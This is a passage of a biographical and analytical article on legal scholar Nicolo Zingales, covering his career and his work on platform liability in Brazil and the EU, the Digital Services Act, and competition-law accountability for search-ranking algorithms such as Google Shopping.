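# Nicolo Zingales: career and work on platform and AI regulation

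## Who is Nicolo Zingales, and how did he come to Rio de Janeiro?

Nicolo Zingales is an Italian-trained legal scholar and a full-time professor at FGV Direito Rio, the law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in Rio de Janeiro. He teaches information law and regulation to undergraduates and to graduate students of regulatory law. According to his faculty page, he works on the roles and responsibilities of platforms and other intermediaries in the digital economy.

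He also coordinates NEEC, the school's research group on e-commerce. The same group appears in English-language biographies as a centre, a cluster or a nucleus, and in GW Competition & Innovation Lab's *Nicolo Zingales* as a "permanent research collective". In 2025 NEEC published an empirical study of data protection in e-commerce and a report on Brazilian lawsuits over standard-essential patents, which are patents a manufacturer must use for its product to follow a technical standard.

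### Online platforms and the laws that apply to them

An online platform is a service, such as a search engine, marketplace or social network, that connects users with content, goods or other users. Much of what people may do on it depends on the terms of service, a contract that the company alone writes and can change. In MediaLaws' *A New Dynamic Coalition on Platform Responsibility within the IGF*, Zingales and two co-authors compared these terms to the law of the land. They said that, unlike a national law, one set of terms can apply in many countries at once, and that a company, unlike a state, does not have to respect constitutional guarantees when it removes a post under its terms.

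National and European law still applies to the company, and Zingales works mostly where competition, data protection and consumer law overlap. Competition law forbids abuse of dominance, which is when a company with great market power excludes rivals or exploits customers. Data protection law governs what a company may do with personal information, and on what grounds. Consumer law forbids any company, dominant or not, from misleading customers or treating them aggressively.

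A single business decision can raise problems under all three, and Zingales (2021), in *Response to CMA Consultation on competition, algorithms and consumer harm*, used WhatsApp as his example. In August 2016 WhatsApp updated its terms so that it could share users' metadata (information about their accounts and messages, not the messages themselves) with its owner, Facebook. A full-screen notice offered users only the option to accept everything, and only those who clicked to read more found out that they could refuse the sharing. WhatsApp also warned that anyone who had not accepted within 30 days would lose the service. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, found this an unfair and aggressive commercial practice and fined WhatsApp €3 million.

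That was a consumer case, but the same conduct can also be challenged under data protection law, since a user who sees only an "accept" button has hardly given real consent. It raises competition concerns too. When the European Commission cleared Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it considered whether a later change of privacy policy might let data flow to Facebook. It gave the point little weight because the markets were changing fast and people used several messaging services at once. But in December 2017, Germany's competition authority took the preliminary view that Facebook was abusing its dominance in the way it collected and used data from third-party sources.

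A fourth subject is intermediary liability, the legal responsibility of an online service for what its users post or do. Zingales's first writing about Brazil was on this subject.

### From Ferrara to Rio

Zingales studied law at two Italian universities, but his biographies differ on the degrees. UFRJ's *Nicolo Zingales*, a CV in a directory of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, lists a first degree in law from Ferrara (2001 to 2005) and a master's from Bologna (2005 to 2007). FGV Direito Rio omits Ferrara and lists a Master of Laws from Bologna. Stanford CIS's *Nicolo Zingales* mentions only "a law degree" from Bologna. The Institute for International Law and Justice (IILJ) at New York University lists the Bologna degree as a JD, an American qualification that Italian universities do not award.

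These probably describe the same education, translated differently. Italian law students of that period usually took a three-year first degree and then a two-year specialist degree, and the second has no exact English name. The Ferrara dates come only from the UFRJ entry.

Bocconi University in Milan awarded Zingales a doctorate in international economic law in 2013, after five years of study. Tilburg University in the Netherlands, which is prominent in some of his biographies, employed him later but did not award the doctorate.

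UFRJ's list of his articles indicates what he worked on in the Bocconi years. In 2008 he compared European and American leniency programmes, under which a cartel member that confesses escapes some or all of its penalty. In 2010 he wrote about the hearing officer, the official who protects a company's right to be heard when the European Commission investigates it. By 2013 he had turned to search engines, which he treated as a problem for both competition policy and data protection together. Most of his later work continues this in some way.

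He also trained as a practising lawyer. OpenForum Europe's *Nicolo Zingales*, a 2023 conference biography, lists legal practice at two international law firms, the European Commission and the European Court of Justice. WILMap's *Nicolo Zingales*, an earlier profile, describes the two European posts as part of his traineeship.

From 2012 to 2013 he held a Global Research Fellowship at IILJ in New York. UFRJ lists the fellowship as postdoctoral work, although it began before he received his doctorate. In 2014 he spent a short research stay at the Graduate Institute in Geneva.

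By the middle of that year he was an assistant professor at Tilburg Law School, and he signed the MediaLaws article as one soon after the European Court of Justice's Google Spain ruling of May 2014. He joined both of Tilburg's research centres in his field. The Tilburg Law and Economics Center (TILEC) brings lawyers and economists together to work on market regulation, and the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT) covers law and technology more broadly. He stayed affiliated with both after he left. Much of his writing from this period is about standard-essential patents, particularly when a patent owner may ask a court to ban a rival's product. NEEC's 2025 report on patent lawsuits belongs to the same line of work.

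He then became a lecturer in competition and information law at the University of Sussex. The University of Sussex's *Nicolo Zingales* lists him as convening modules on competition, intellectual property, and privacy and data protection, and teaching some sports law. FGV Direito Rio says he spent two years at Tilburg and three in England, which would put the move to Sussex in about 2016. These figures must be rounded, because he was at Tilburg by mid-2014 and still in England more than five years later.

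Zingales became an associate professor at the University of Leeds in June 2019, according to MyData's *Nicolo Zingales*. Digital Watch's *Dynamic coalition on platform responsibility* (2019) records him still speaking as a Leeds academic on 27 November 2019. By 11 December 2020, when he spoke at a MyData online conference, he was a professor at FGV and already ran its e-commerce group, so he took up the Rio post between those two dates.

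He already knew the school. IILJ's biography, which dates from his time at Sussex, lists an earlier research appointment at FGV. In 2015 he had published an article on whether Brazil's approach to intermediary liability could serve as a model for the world. Luca Belli, his closest collaborator since 2014, was a professor at FGV.

### Luca Belli and the platform coalition

Belli is professor of digital governance and regulation at FGV Direito Rio and holds a doctorate in public law from Université Paris Panthéon-Assas. He directs the law school's Center for Technology and Society (CTS) and CyberBRICS, a project on digital policy in the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and later members), according to *Walter Britto Gaspar*, a page on The Portobello Bookshop's site with biographies of both men. Zingales is on the same faculty and is also a researcher at CTS.

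Their partnership goes further back, to at least 2014, when Belli, then a doctoral student in Paris, founded a group on platform responsibility with Zingales and Primavera De Filippi, a researcher at France's national research centre. The group was a "dynamic coalition" of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual United Nations meeting where governments, companies, academics and campaigners discuss internet policy. The IGF has no power to make binding rules, and much of its work between meetings happens in these coalitions, which are open groups on a single topic.

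In IGF's *Dynamic Coalition on Platform Responsibility (DC PR)*, the founders proposed to write model clauses that any platform could copy into its terms of service, beginning with clauses on the removal of content. Members would first collect platforms' existing clauses and appeal procedures. They would then circulate drafts on a mailing list, settle the wording by "rough consensus", and give each clause a label, as Creative Commons does with its copyright licences. The label was the important part because hardly anyone reads terms of service, but people can recognise a label. The founders hoped that users would favour the platforms that carried one and so push the market towards better terms.

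This depends on users caring enough to switch and having somewhere to switch to, which is a lot to expect in markets where one company dominates. Still, the founders' list of interested parties includes employees of Google and Facebook, as well as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and La Quadrature du Net, two groups that campaign for digital rights.

The first meeting, at the IGF in 2014, widened the plan. Zingales and Belli noted in *Report of the “inception” meeting at the 2014 IGF* that participants found the complaint procedures in terms of service opaque and lacking a common standard. Several insisted that any framework should distinguish between large and small platforms, and between adults and children. The participants agreed to produce recommendations on how a company should check its own respect for human rights before writing the model clauses.

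The recommendations seem to have had more influence than the labels. In a later document that IGF published, the coalition said that many elements of its recommendations reappear in a 2018 recommendation on the roles and responsibilities of internet intermediaries by the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation of 46 European states. This is the coalition's own account, and Council of Europe recommendations do not bind governments. IGF reported that the coalition also produced a book on platform regulation in 2017 and was planning its tenth anniversary for 2024.

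The two have published together steadily since then. They edited a glossary of platform law with their colleague Yasmin Curzi (2021) and have written about facial recognition in Brazil and data protection in Latin America. Both are also directors of CPDP LatAm, the Latin American edition of a Brussels conference on computers, privacy and data protection.

### Competition authorities and the BRICS+ forum

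Zingales's other large commitment is directing the BRICS+ Digital Competition Forum, which brings officials from the competition authorities of the BRICS and other countries to Rio to compare cases with one another and with academics. HSE's *BRICS+ Digital Competition Forum* (2022), the agenda of the November 2022 meeting, lists Zingales, Belli, the law school's dean and Alexey Ivanov as welcoming the guests. Ivanov, who has remained a partner, runs the BRICS Competition Law and Policy Centre at HSE, a university in Moscow. By 2024 the forum's declared aim had grown to "harmonized approaches" among the authorities, according to CyberBRICS's *3rd BRICS + Digital Competition Forum* (2024).

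The fourth forum took place on 27 and 28 November 2025. Its programme, CyberBRICS's *4th BRICS+ Digital Competition Forum* (2025), scheduled officials from South Africa, Russia, India, China, Indonesia and Colombia to report on their recent cases, and Zingales to chair a session on how AI providers gain an advantage from their own users' data, content and labour. Much of the first day dealt with the grain trade, on the argument that competition lawyers talk too much about the same few consumer platforms.

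FGV held the event with Ivanov's centre and CADE, Brazil's competition authority. Zingales used it to support bill 4675 of 2025, which would give CADE new tools for digital markets. In FGV's *Forum gathers international authorities to discuss digital competition and antitrust regulation*, he spoke of "a true spring of antitrust law renewal" and hoped that such discussions would help the bill pass. The forum lets authorities exchange ideas, but its director also wants a particular reform, one that would benefit CADE, his co-organiser.

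He is also CADE's non-governmental adviser in the International Competition Network, an association of competition authorities worldwide that invites academics and private lawyers to join its working groups. He had advised the network before he moved to Brazil. CyberBRICS's *BRICS in the Digital economy* records that he contributed to a report by the BRICS authorities' working group on the digital economy, which CADE coordinates. The report deals with how to measure market power, assess mergers and design remedies in digital markets. HSE described a meeting at which Zingales presented a digital markets report that CADE had prepared with its BRICS counterparts. Its main point was that the authorities should first agree on what they mean by terms like "digital platform" and "digital ecosystem".

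### Other affiliations and private practice

MyData is an international non-profit that wants people to have more control over the data that companies hold about them. Zingales was a founding member, ran its London hub, and now leads the Brazilian one. He is interested in "infomediaries", businesses that manage personal data on people's behalf. One example is a personal data store, in which people keep their own data and decide who may use it. In 2019 he was writing a book on how the law encourages and regulates such businesses.

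He is an affiliate scholar, a title for outside researchers, at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). He has contributed entries on South African legislation to WILMap, Stanford's online map of intermediary liability laws around the world. He gained that expertise earlier, as a fellow at Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, and as a consultant on internet freedom for the organisations APC and CIPESA. He is also a consultant to the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), though neither FGV Direito Rio nor Stanford CIS names the project.

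Zingales has had two connections with industry that are relevant to his proposals on platform regulation. His fellowship at Research ICT Africa was a Google Policy Fellowship, part of a scheme that Google set up to place researchers with policy organisations. And in March 2021 he told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, that he was self-employed in the United Kingdom alongside his FGV post. His firm, Zingales consultancy, advised clients, whom he did not name, on competition and platform regulation. He disclosed this at the start of the letter in which he discussed WhatsApp. In that letter he also urged the CMA to consider a safe harbour, a rule that would shield companies from liability for their algorithms if they met certain conditions.

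## What does he think platforms owe for their users' content?

Since 2014, Brazil has had a safe harbour for users' content in Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, its framework law on internet rights and duties. For example, the victim of a defamatory video can sue the person who posted it, but can hold the platform liable only if it fails to comply with a court order to remove the video.

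The rule rests on the idea that a company will delete lawful posts to be safe if it becomes liable as soon as anyone complains, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Brazil's legislators wanted a judge to look at the post first. They tried to make this easier for victims by letting them bring claims in small-claims courts without a lawyer and allowing the judge to order removal before the case ends. Platforms could still delete posts under their own terms of service.

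Different rules apply to non-consensual intimate images and to copyright. Under Article 21, a platform must promptly remove nude or sexual images published without the consent of someone shown in them, once that person complains, even without a court order. The Marco Civil left copyright to a future law. In the meantime, according to Global Network Initiative's *From Shield to Scrutiny*, courts kept to "notice and takedown", under which a platform must act once the rights holder notifies it. Companies that only connect people to the internet are not liable for users' content.

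### The 2015 article

While still at Tilburg, Zingales asked in *The Brazilian approach to internet intermediary liability* (2015) whether this law could be a "blueprint for a global regime". He thought the world needed such a regime because the same multinational companies face conflicting national rules.

He admired how Brazil made the law as much as what was in it. The law began as a response to the Azeredo bill of 2008, which would have forced internet providers to keep data on their users for three years. The bill would also have made it a crime to access data without the owner's permission, which by his account about 60% of Brazilians were doing. Opponents argued that the country needed a civil law for the internet before a criminal one. The government and FGV's Center for Technology and Society drafted a civil law together and put it online, where it received about 2,000 comments.

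Until 2014, Brazilian courts applied general civil and consumer law to platforms, and sometimes came close to imposing strict liability (liability without fault). Zingales called the new protection for connection providers and content hosts "a remarkable achievement".

He was less happy about copyright. Globo, a powerful Brazilian media group, led the opposition to the court-order rule, and legislators exempted copyright so that the industry would not block the whole bill. Zingales observed that rights holders usually beat users in such negotiations because they are better organised. He blamed the same lobby when NETmundial, a global meeting on internet governance, produced a text on intermediary liability that put economic growth ahead of human rights. But he did not think the late deals discredited public consultation. People will push back when a draft neglects their interests, and he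 saw the exceptions as evidence that one rule cannot suit every kind of content.

His answer to the question in his title was a qualified yes. He thought other countries could borrow Brazil's method and start from fundamental rights, as Brazil did, without copying the articles of its law. He proposed five principles (freedom of expression, access, privacy and data protection, due process, and a free and open internet) and a global forum to work out the details. He left open the hard questions of who would set up the forum and what legal force its conclusions would have.

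He also wrote in the article that immunity can give companies bad incentives and even harm the freedom of speech it exists to serve, a doubt that became important later. He considered immunity a useful minimum standard, but one that gave no guidance on how a responsible platform should behave.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

He and Belli later wrote "Platform value(s): A multidimensional framework for online responsibility". It opened the collection that their coalition on platform responsibility presented at the IGF in November 2019, and a law journal published it in 2020. Its subtitle indicates that it covers responsibility in a wider sense than liability in court.

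In 2022 the European Union adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets out in detail what a careful platform has to do. Zingales welcomed it in the Verfassungsblog essay *The DSA as a paradigm shift for online intermediaries’ due diligence* (2022). He described the DSA's method as "meta-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules for managing risk, and a public regulator checks them and can punish the company if the rules fall short.

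The DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to regularly assess the systemic risks of their services, including those from their algorithms, and to take reasonable measures against these risks. At least once a year they must pay an independent auditor to check their compliance. They must send the audit report to the regulators, publish it within three months, and report on how they have followed the auditor's recommendations. If the regulators find the measures inadequate, they can ask for changes and eventually impose fines.

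Zingales thought this suited a field where nobody yet knows which measures work. Each company can fit the rules to its own service and change them quickly, and it bears much of the cost. But he saw several ways for the system to fail:

- **Money.** The European Commission charges these companies a supervisory fee, with a cap of 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. He doubted that this would cover the cost of supervising a company that refuses to cooperate.
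- **Evasion.** A company can write rules that look compliant and defeat the law's purpose. Outsiders may notice late, because the risk assessments become public only months after the fact, and researchers may not get complete data.
- **Auditors.** The DSA limits an auditor's other business with the client, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Zingales was persuaded that only public auditing could solve this, provided that the public auditors were themselves protected from industry influence.

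He worried most about countries that copied the DSA without its institutions. His example was Brazil, where Congress was debating a bill under which platforms would create their own self-regulatory body to write codes of conduct and do most of the monitoring and enforcement. No public authority would approve the codes. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which has 21 members from government, business, civil society and science, would issue guidelines and certify that the industry body complied with the bill's principles. He expected such arrangements wherever regulators are short of money and public trust, and expected users to be less protected as a result.

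### Liability in proportion to risk

In April 2023, while Brazil's Supreme Court was considering whether Article 19 was constitutional, Zingales signed a brief filed by ABCID, an association of digital inclusion centres, as *amicus curiae*, an outsider whom the court allows to advise it. Belli and three other FGV colleagues, Daniel Dias, Walter Gaspar and Yasmin Curzi, also signed, as did the lawyer André Mendes. The five academics were asking the court to rethink the Marco Civil, which their own law school had helped to draft. They published much the same argument in *Plataformas no Marco Civil da Internet* (Dias, Belli and colleagues, 2023), and FGV Direito Rio lists an English version as a chapter in a Routledge handbook (2026).

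Their argument starts from how much platforms have changed. When legislators around the world wrote the first liability rules, most hosts were small or medium-sized and used simple software. The ABCID brief describes how Facebook's feed changed from a chronological list to one that ranked posts by "likes" from 2009, by the time users spent on them from 2016 and by emotional reactions from 2017. It also recounts how the scholar Zeynep Tufekci found her standard Facebook feed full of the Ice Bucket Challenge in 2014, when protests began in Ferguson, Missouri, after the killing of a black teenager. She saw the protests only when she switched to chronological order.

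Dias and colleagues conclude that a company actively shapes what users read when it picks posts for each of them based on a personal profile. They would still treat the company as a mere intermediary if users knew what the recommendation system was for and could control the criteria it applied to them. Otherwise they would treat it as a co-author, and Article 19 would no longer protect it, because that article covers only content "generated by third parties". Most large social networks would probably fail this test, so the proposal is much tougher than it first appears.

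The brief draws support from foreign courts. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a news site had to pay €320 for defamatory comments under an article, partly because the site encouraged comments for profit. A year later the same court ruled for a Hungarian site, Index.hu, whose users' comments had done little damage. In both cases, the judges considered what the host did and how much harm followed. But the cases concerned comments under news articles, so they support the argument about recommendation systems only by analogy.

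The rest of the proposal is a sliding scale based on a platform's size and the risk from its moderation and recommendation systems. To decide when a risk is systemic, the authors borrow three criteria from financial regulation. The first is the number of users, because a large audience lets content spread widely and unpredictably. The second is how closely the service connects many different actors, because those connections spread harm further and put more people in a position to abuse the system. The third is how dependent users are on the service.

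WhatsApp is their example of dependence. In 2021 it told users that it would share their metadata with Facebook's other services, and that anyone who refused would lose its main functions. Nearly everyone accepted. The authors think users had no real alternative, partly because Brazilian mobile plans often include free data for a few dominant apps and charge heavily for the rest of the internet. (Their definition of a platform comes from Belli, Zingales and Curzi's *Glossary of platform law and policy terms* (2021), a 324-page reference work by the platform coalition.)

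The duties at the two ends of the scale, and those that apply to everyone, are as follows.

| Platform | Duties | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any platform that wants Article 19's protection | Run a complaints channel, handle complaints with basic care, give users timely information, and moderate content where there is systemic risk | A right is worth little without a remedy, and online the remedy depends on the platform |
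| Small or medium, with low-risk systems | Otherwise the present rule: obey court orders | It resembles the companies that legislators had in mind |
| Large, with high-risk systems | Also provide fast human review of takedown decisions, transparency reports, user control over recommendations and regular independent audits | It can spread illegal content to a huge audience, and it profits from steering what users see |

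The brief cites posts glorifying school massacres that spread on Brazilian social media in March and April 2023. The Ministry of Justice issued an emergency order about them. Under the brief's approach, if such a post appeared on a small hobby forum that shows posts only to people who subscribe to a topic, the forum would need a working complaints channel but would normally owe damages only if it ignored a court order.

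Now suppose the same post appears on a network with tens of millions of users, and the network's software recommends it to teenagers whose profiles suggest an interest in violence. The network would have to act on complaints without waiting for a judge, reduce the risk, have people review disputed decisions quickly, and let auditors examine the recommendation system. If the teenagers had no control over the recommendations, the network would count as a co-author and lose all protection for that post.

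The brief says little about platforms between the two ends it describes. It gives no number of users at which the heavier duties begin, calling that a political choice for parliament. It points to Germany, whose social media law applied to networks with more than two million registered users there. Leaving the threshold to parliament is reasonable, but a court that adopted the brief's reading before parliament acted would have to classify each company case by case, and a medium-sized platform could not know its duties in advance.

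### Would platforms delete too much?

The main objection to wider liability, and the one that led to Article 19, is that companies will delete whatever looks doubtful, because a platform earns almost nothing from any single post while a lawsuit over it can be expensive. Automated moderation makes this worse because software is bad at judging context, and Dias and colleagues themselves cite several studies that found substantial risks of overblocking. In 2015 Zingales also relied on a joint declaration by four international experts on free expression, who warned against removal rules that bypass the courts.

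The authors reply that people assume the chilling effect more often than they demonstrate it. They cite two American law professors, Leslie Kendrick and Mary Anne Franks, who both found little evidence for it. They also argue that weak moderation silences people too. In Norwegian surveys of about 50,000 social media users, women who had been attacked online were more likely to stop giving their opinions there. A project that tracked Brazil's 2020 local elections found that women candidates received more than 40 gender-based insults a day on Twitter. In an American survey, women were more willing to post when the law restricted online abuse.

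They add that a platform has many options short of deletion, such as putting a warning on a post, no longer recommending it, closing the comments or cutting off the author's earnings from it. Article 19 accounts only for removal and inaction. Waiting for a court also delays help for victims, and the ABCID brief estimates the delay from a study of Brazil's federal small-claims courts. A case there takes nine months on average and an appeal can take another twelve, so a victim who fails to get an early order may wait 21 months.

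This reply is only partly convincing. It shows that harassment drives people out of public debate and that Article 19 left many of them without a quick remedy. It does not show that platforms under wider liability would leave lawful speech alone, since both harms can occur together. Even according to the brief, the court-order rule promotes free expression because platforms do not have to remove critical posts out of fear. The proposal's design answers the objection better, because a company with milder options and a duty to review its removals has less reason to delete everything. How much less would depend on how strictly courts applied the duty.

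### The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling

The leading case began in São Paulo soon after the Marco Civil came into force. A woman found a Facebook profile that impersonated her and insulted her friends, and Facebook did not take it down when she complained. In 2025 the Supreme Court used the case to declare Article 19 partially unconstitutional. According to the Global Network Initiative, the court found that the 2014 limit on platforms' liability no longer protected fundamental rights or democracy.

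The authors had identified the same problem, but they wanted the court to keep Article 19 and interpret it narrowly, so that it protected only platforms that took due care, given their size and capacity. The court instead struck down part of the article and wrote new rules.

The closest match is the court's treatment of certain listed kinds of illegal content. According to Chambers' *Brazilian Supreme Court modifies the Internet Civil Framework and expands platform liability*, a platform is liable for these only after a "systemic failure", meaning that it did not take adequate measures to prevent or remove them. A single illegal post is not enough. Like the authors, the court looks at how the company runs its service as a whole. But the authors' "systemic risk" is mostly about the platform's size and its hold over users, whereas the court's test starts from the kind of content.

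They were further apart on notice and takedown. Before the final decision, EFF, the American digital rights group, reported that the justices were likely to make it the general rule, on the model of Article 21. The ABCID brief had considered the jurist Anderson Schreiber's version of that idea and called it less than ideal, because it kept the choice between deletion and inaction and covered only harm to personal rights such as privacy and honour.

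It is unclear whether any of the justices cited the brief or the article. The similarities are weak evidence of influence, because the justices could have taken the idea from the German and European laws that the authors drew on, which contain comparable duties.

The ruling also leaves open a problem that Zingales raised in 2022. Ramênia Vieira of Intervozes, a Brazilian group that campaigns for communication rights, told APC that without a detailed law, companies could end up with too much power to decide what stays online. She called for independent supervisory bodies. Zingales and his co-authors had accepted that large platforms should make the first decision on a complaint, since they have the staff and the software, as long as public authorities made the final one. They too said that parliament should write the full framework.

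### Disinformation in elections

During election campaigns, Brazilian platforms are also subject to rules from the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which issues resolutions on how to apply electoral law. Recent resolutions have focused on disinformation. In *TSE, Plataformas Digitais e Desinformação* (2024; FGV Direito Rio lists the book under 2025), Zingales, Lucena and colleagues explain the main concepts in these resolutions, comment on individual articles, and compare them with Brazilian and foreign laws and with judgments of the European and Inter-American human rights courts.

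The book is partly about how far an electoral court may go. According to FGV, it examines similar arrangements abroad and sets out the limits that follow from proportionality, the principle that a restriction on a right must not go further than its purpose justifies. Zingales said at the time that a lot of disinformation was circulating about the TSE's own actions, and that people needed to understand both its legal tools and "the limits of their application". The ABCID brief had applied the same principle to Article 19, where the complaint was that the law gave free expression too much protection and other rights too little. With the TSE, the concern is instead that the court's measures against disinformation may restrict too much speech.

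## When should a company answer for what its algorithm does?

A platform can also do harm without hosting any illegal content. If a search engine changes its ranking rules, a shop may drop from the first page of results to the fourth and lose most of its customers. The engineers who wrote the new rules may never have thought about that shop. In *Antitrust intent in an age of algorithmic nudging*, Zingales (2019) considered when competition law should hold a dominant company liable for such harm.

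### Intent in competition law

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits abuse of dominance and does not mention intent. In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), the EU's Court of Justice called abuse an "objective concept", meaning conduct by which a dominant company weakens competition through methods that differ from those of normal competition. Lawyers commonly take this to mean that the company's state of mind is irrelevant. Zingales thought that some form of fault was still necessary. On his reading, a company is not liable for a clerical mistake or computer error that it could not reasonably have prevented.

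Zingales distinguishes two kinds of intent. Subjective intent is what the company had in mind, and the evidence for it is usually e-mails and internal documents. Objective intent is what a court infers from the company's business decisions by asking what results a reasonable company would have expected from them.

The *AKZO* case (1991), about a chemicals company that undercut a rival called ECS, shows how the two work together. A dominant company that sells below its average variable cost loses money on every sale, so the court presumes it wants to drive rivals out. A price above that level but below average total cost could have an innocent explanation, so the court also needs proof of a plan. In AKZO's case, it found one in an internal document. AKZO had offered a customer a price well below ECS's, when a smaller cut would have won the order.

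Zingales concluded from this and four other cases that subjective intent can settle an ambiguous case or support a strong one, but should not count where harm to competition is unlikely. Managers often tell their staff to crush the competition, which proves little by itself.

Zingales's view that abuse requires fault is strongest for fines, because an EU regulation allows them only when a company acted intentionally or negligently. It is more doubtful when an authority just orders the company to stop. In *AstraZeneca* (2010), the company had given patent offices misleading information to get longer protection for a medicine. The EU's General Court said that it did not need proof of bad faith to find an abuse, but also that a dominant company must at least tell the authorities about its errors. Zingales read the second point as a duty of care, which supported his view, and he looked for a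 similar duty in the Google Shopping decision.

### The Google Shopping decision

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for self-preferencing, or favouring its own services over those of rivals. Google showed its own price-comparison service prominently in its search results. Algorithms that could push rival comparison sites down the page, including one called Panda, did not apply to Google's service. The Commission also had an internal message in which the engineering director responsible for Froogle, an earlier version of the service, wrote that "Froogle stinks" and that its pages would probably need a lot of special treatment to rank well.

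Zingales accepted that this was convincing evidence of a general plan, but he objected that the Commission never identified the duty of care that Google had breached when it designed its algorithms. The Commission said that the law forbids abuse "irrespective of any fault", and ordered Google to treat rivals equally. He thought this came close to strict liability for any dominant company whose algorithm happens to favour it. Designers cannot foresee every effect of a ranking rule, especially when the system keeps learning by itself.

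He also thought the Commission had set no minimum level of harm. He asked whether it would be an abuse to put one of two equivalent products on page one and the other on page two, and whether a company could be liable for a rule it applied to everyone if its rivals still did worse under it.

These are good questions for later cases, but Google's own conduct was not a hard case. Somebody has to decide to exempt a service from a penalty, and the effect on rivals is easy to foresee. The Commission also said it objected only to Google's failure to apply its relevance standards to its own service, not to the standards themselves. This implies a fairly clear duty to apply the same standards to its own service, even if the Commission did not call it a duty. The position of a company that does apply the same rule to everyone remains unclear.

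### How the safe harbour would work

The first of Zingales's two proposals was a test of "qualified intent", which would limit when an authority can rely on a company's state of mind. The harm must be foreseeable to that particular company, given what it knew or recklessly ignored. It must also be more likely than not, and follow without any unusual action by competitors or consumers. He wanted to judge dominant companies by their own knowledge because they often have more data than anyone else and can predict more. But recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so a company that simply failed to check might escape liability.

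The second proposal, a safe harbour, deals with that gap by setting out what a company should check. He modelled it on the EU's E-commerce Directive of 2000, which protects a company that hosts users' content as long as it does not know that the content is illegal. For rankings, the company would have to do the following:

1. Before it launches a change, it tests whether the algorithm is biased against any class of business and reduces the bias it finds. It keeps a record that a competition authority or a court can inspect. It might also have to set a level of harm above which it must change the rule.
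2. It sets up a procedure for businesses that think the algorithm has put them at a disadvantage. They send a notice, and the company must reply promptly with an explanation. He called this "notice and explanation".
3. It submits to an independent body, to which a business can turn if the explanation does not convince it. The body can order the company to adjust the ranking, decide who pays the costs and penalise baseless complaints.

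A company that did all this would be immune from competition liability for its algorithm's results. It would lose that immunity if it learned of facts that made the harm apparent, even if nobody had sent a notice.

In a dispute, a competitor or an authority would first have to prove that the company treated businesses differently, and the burden would then shift to the company to justify the difference. Here Zingales wrote that a company that had followed the procedure would have a "presumption of legality". That seems weaker than immunity, since an opponent can normally rebut a presumption. He did not explain how to reconcile the two.

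He wanted a separate body because courts and authorities are slow. Rivals complained about Google Shopping in November 2009, and the Commission took more than seven years to decide.

In an invented example, a dominant search engine that also runs a shopping service starts to demote pages with a lot of copied text. Lantern, a small price-comparison site, copies its product descriptions from retailers and falls from the first page of results to the fourth. The search engine's shopping service uses the same descriptions, but it appears in a box that the new rule does not affect.

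Suppose the search engine tested the change, found a modest effect on comparison sites, softened the rule a little and went ahead. Lantern sends a notice, and the search engine replies that the site has too much copied text. Lantern then goes to the independent body and shows that the search engine's own service has the same text and no penalty. The search engine must then justify the exemption. If it cannot, the body can order it to move Lantern back up, but the search engine faces no competition fine because it followed the procedure. It would lose that protection if its own analysts had reported a month earlier that the rule was driving rival sites out of business and nobody had acted.

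### Cost and box-ticking

All this would be expensive. Zingales conceded that the cost of handling and judging complaints weighed heavily against relying on complaints alone, which is partly why he added testing in advance. He also argued that platforms could use resources they already need for other work, such as moderating content. This is more plausible for the complaints desk than for the testing, which requires people who can measure how a ranking change affects thousands of businesses, though a dominant search engine can afford to hire them. The cost may be a bigger problem for complainants, because a site that has just lost most of its visitors may not want to risk a penalty for a baseless complaint.

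He said less about the risk that a company could choose an easy test, file the results and claim immunity. The presumption of legality would depend on "industry due diligence", so companies might end up writing much of the standard themselves.

Three years later he criticised a similar arrangement in an American bill, the DETOUR Act of 2019. The bill would have let professional associations define acceptable design for online services, creating a safe harbour for their members. In *Aceitabilidade do nudging*, Zingales and Bakonyi (2022) called this highly vulnerable to regulatory capture because the bill did not require the associations to be transparent or to include different sectors of society. Zingales's own safe harbour has better protections, since outsiders could inspect the records and an independent body would hear disputes. But he did not specify who would set the tests, and if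 the industry set them, his scheme could be captured too.

### What the law did next

Google lost its final appeal in September 2024. The Court of Justice held that a dominant company does not automatically commit an abuse by favouring its own service, and that it depends on the circumstances. In Google's case, comparison sites relied heavily on traffic from its search results and could not effectively replace it. The ruling provides some of the limit Zingales had asked for, but the court based it on market conditions and did not set a standard of care for people who design algorithms.

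By then the EU had also adopted a simpler rule for the largest platforms. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 forbids companies the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" from ranking their own services more favourably than rivals' services. The Commission does not have to prove intent or harm, and a gatekeeper cannot earn immunity by testing its algorithm. If Lantern were a gatekeeper for its search engine, the exemption for its shopping service would probably break the law by itself. For the few companies it covers, the DMA gives more certainty than the 2017 decision did, without needing a safe harbour.

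Brazil may also set rules in advance. Vilanova (2026), in *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*, reported on 17 November that deputies were still negotiating a bill that would extend CADE's powers over large platforms and impose new duties on companies of "systemic relevance".

The closest law to notice and explanation is EU Regulation 2019/1150, on fairness between platforms and the businesses that use them. It was still a proposal when Zingales wrote his article, and he noted that it would require explanations and alternative dispute resolution. The final version requires platforms to disclose the main parameters behind their rankings. All but small platforms must also handle complaints from business users and name mediators. But the mediators cannot impose a result, and complying with the regulation does not exempt a platform from competition law. The complaint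 rules do not cover search engines, so Lantern could not use them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation, saying that newer laws cover much of the same ground.

### When is a nudge acceptable?

A ranking is a form of nudging, which means steering people's choices through the way options are presented, without removing any. Companies can also nudge without an algorithm. Microsoft pre-installed its Media Player with Windows, and Google got phone makers to pre-install its search and browser apps. Users could still choose a rival product, but many people keep whatever they find on a new device.

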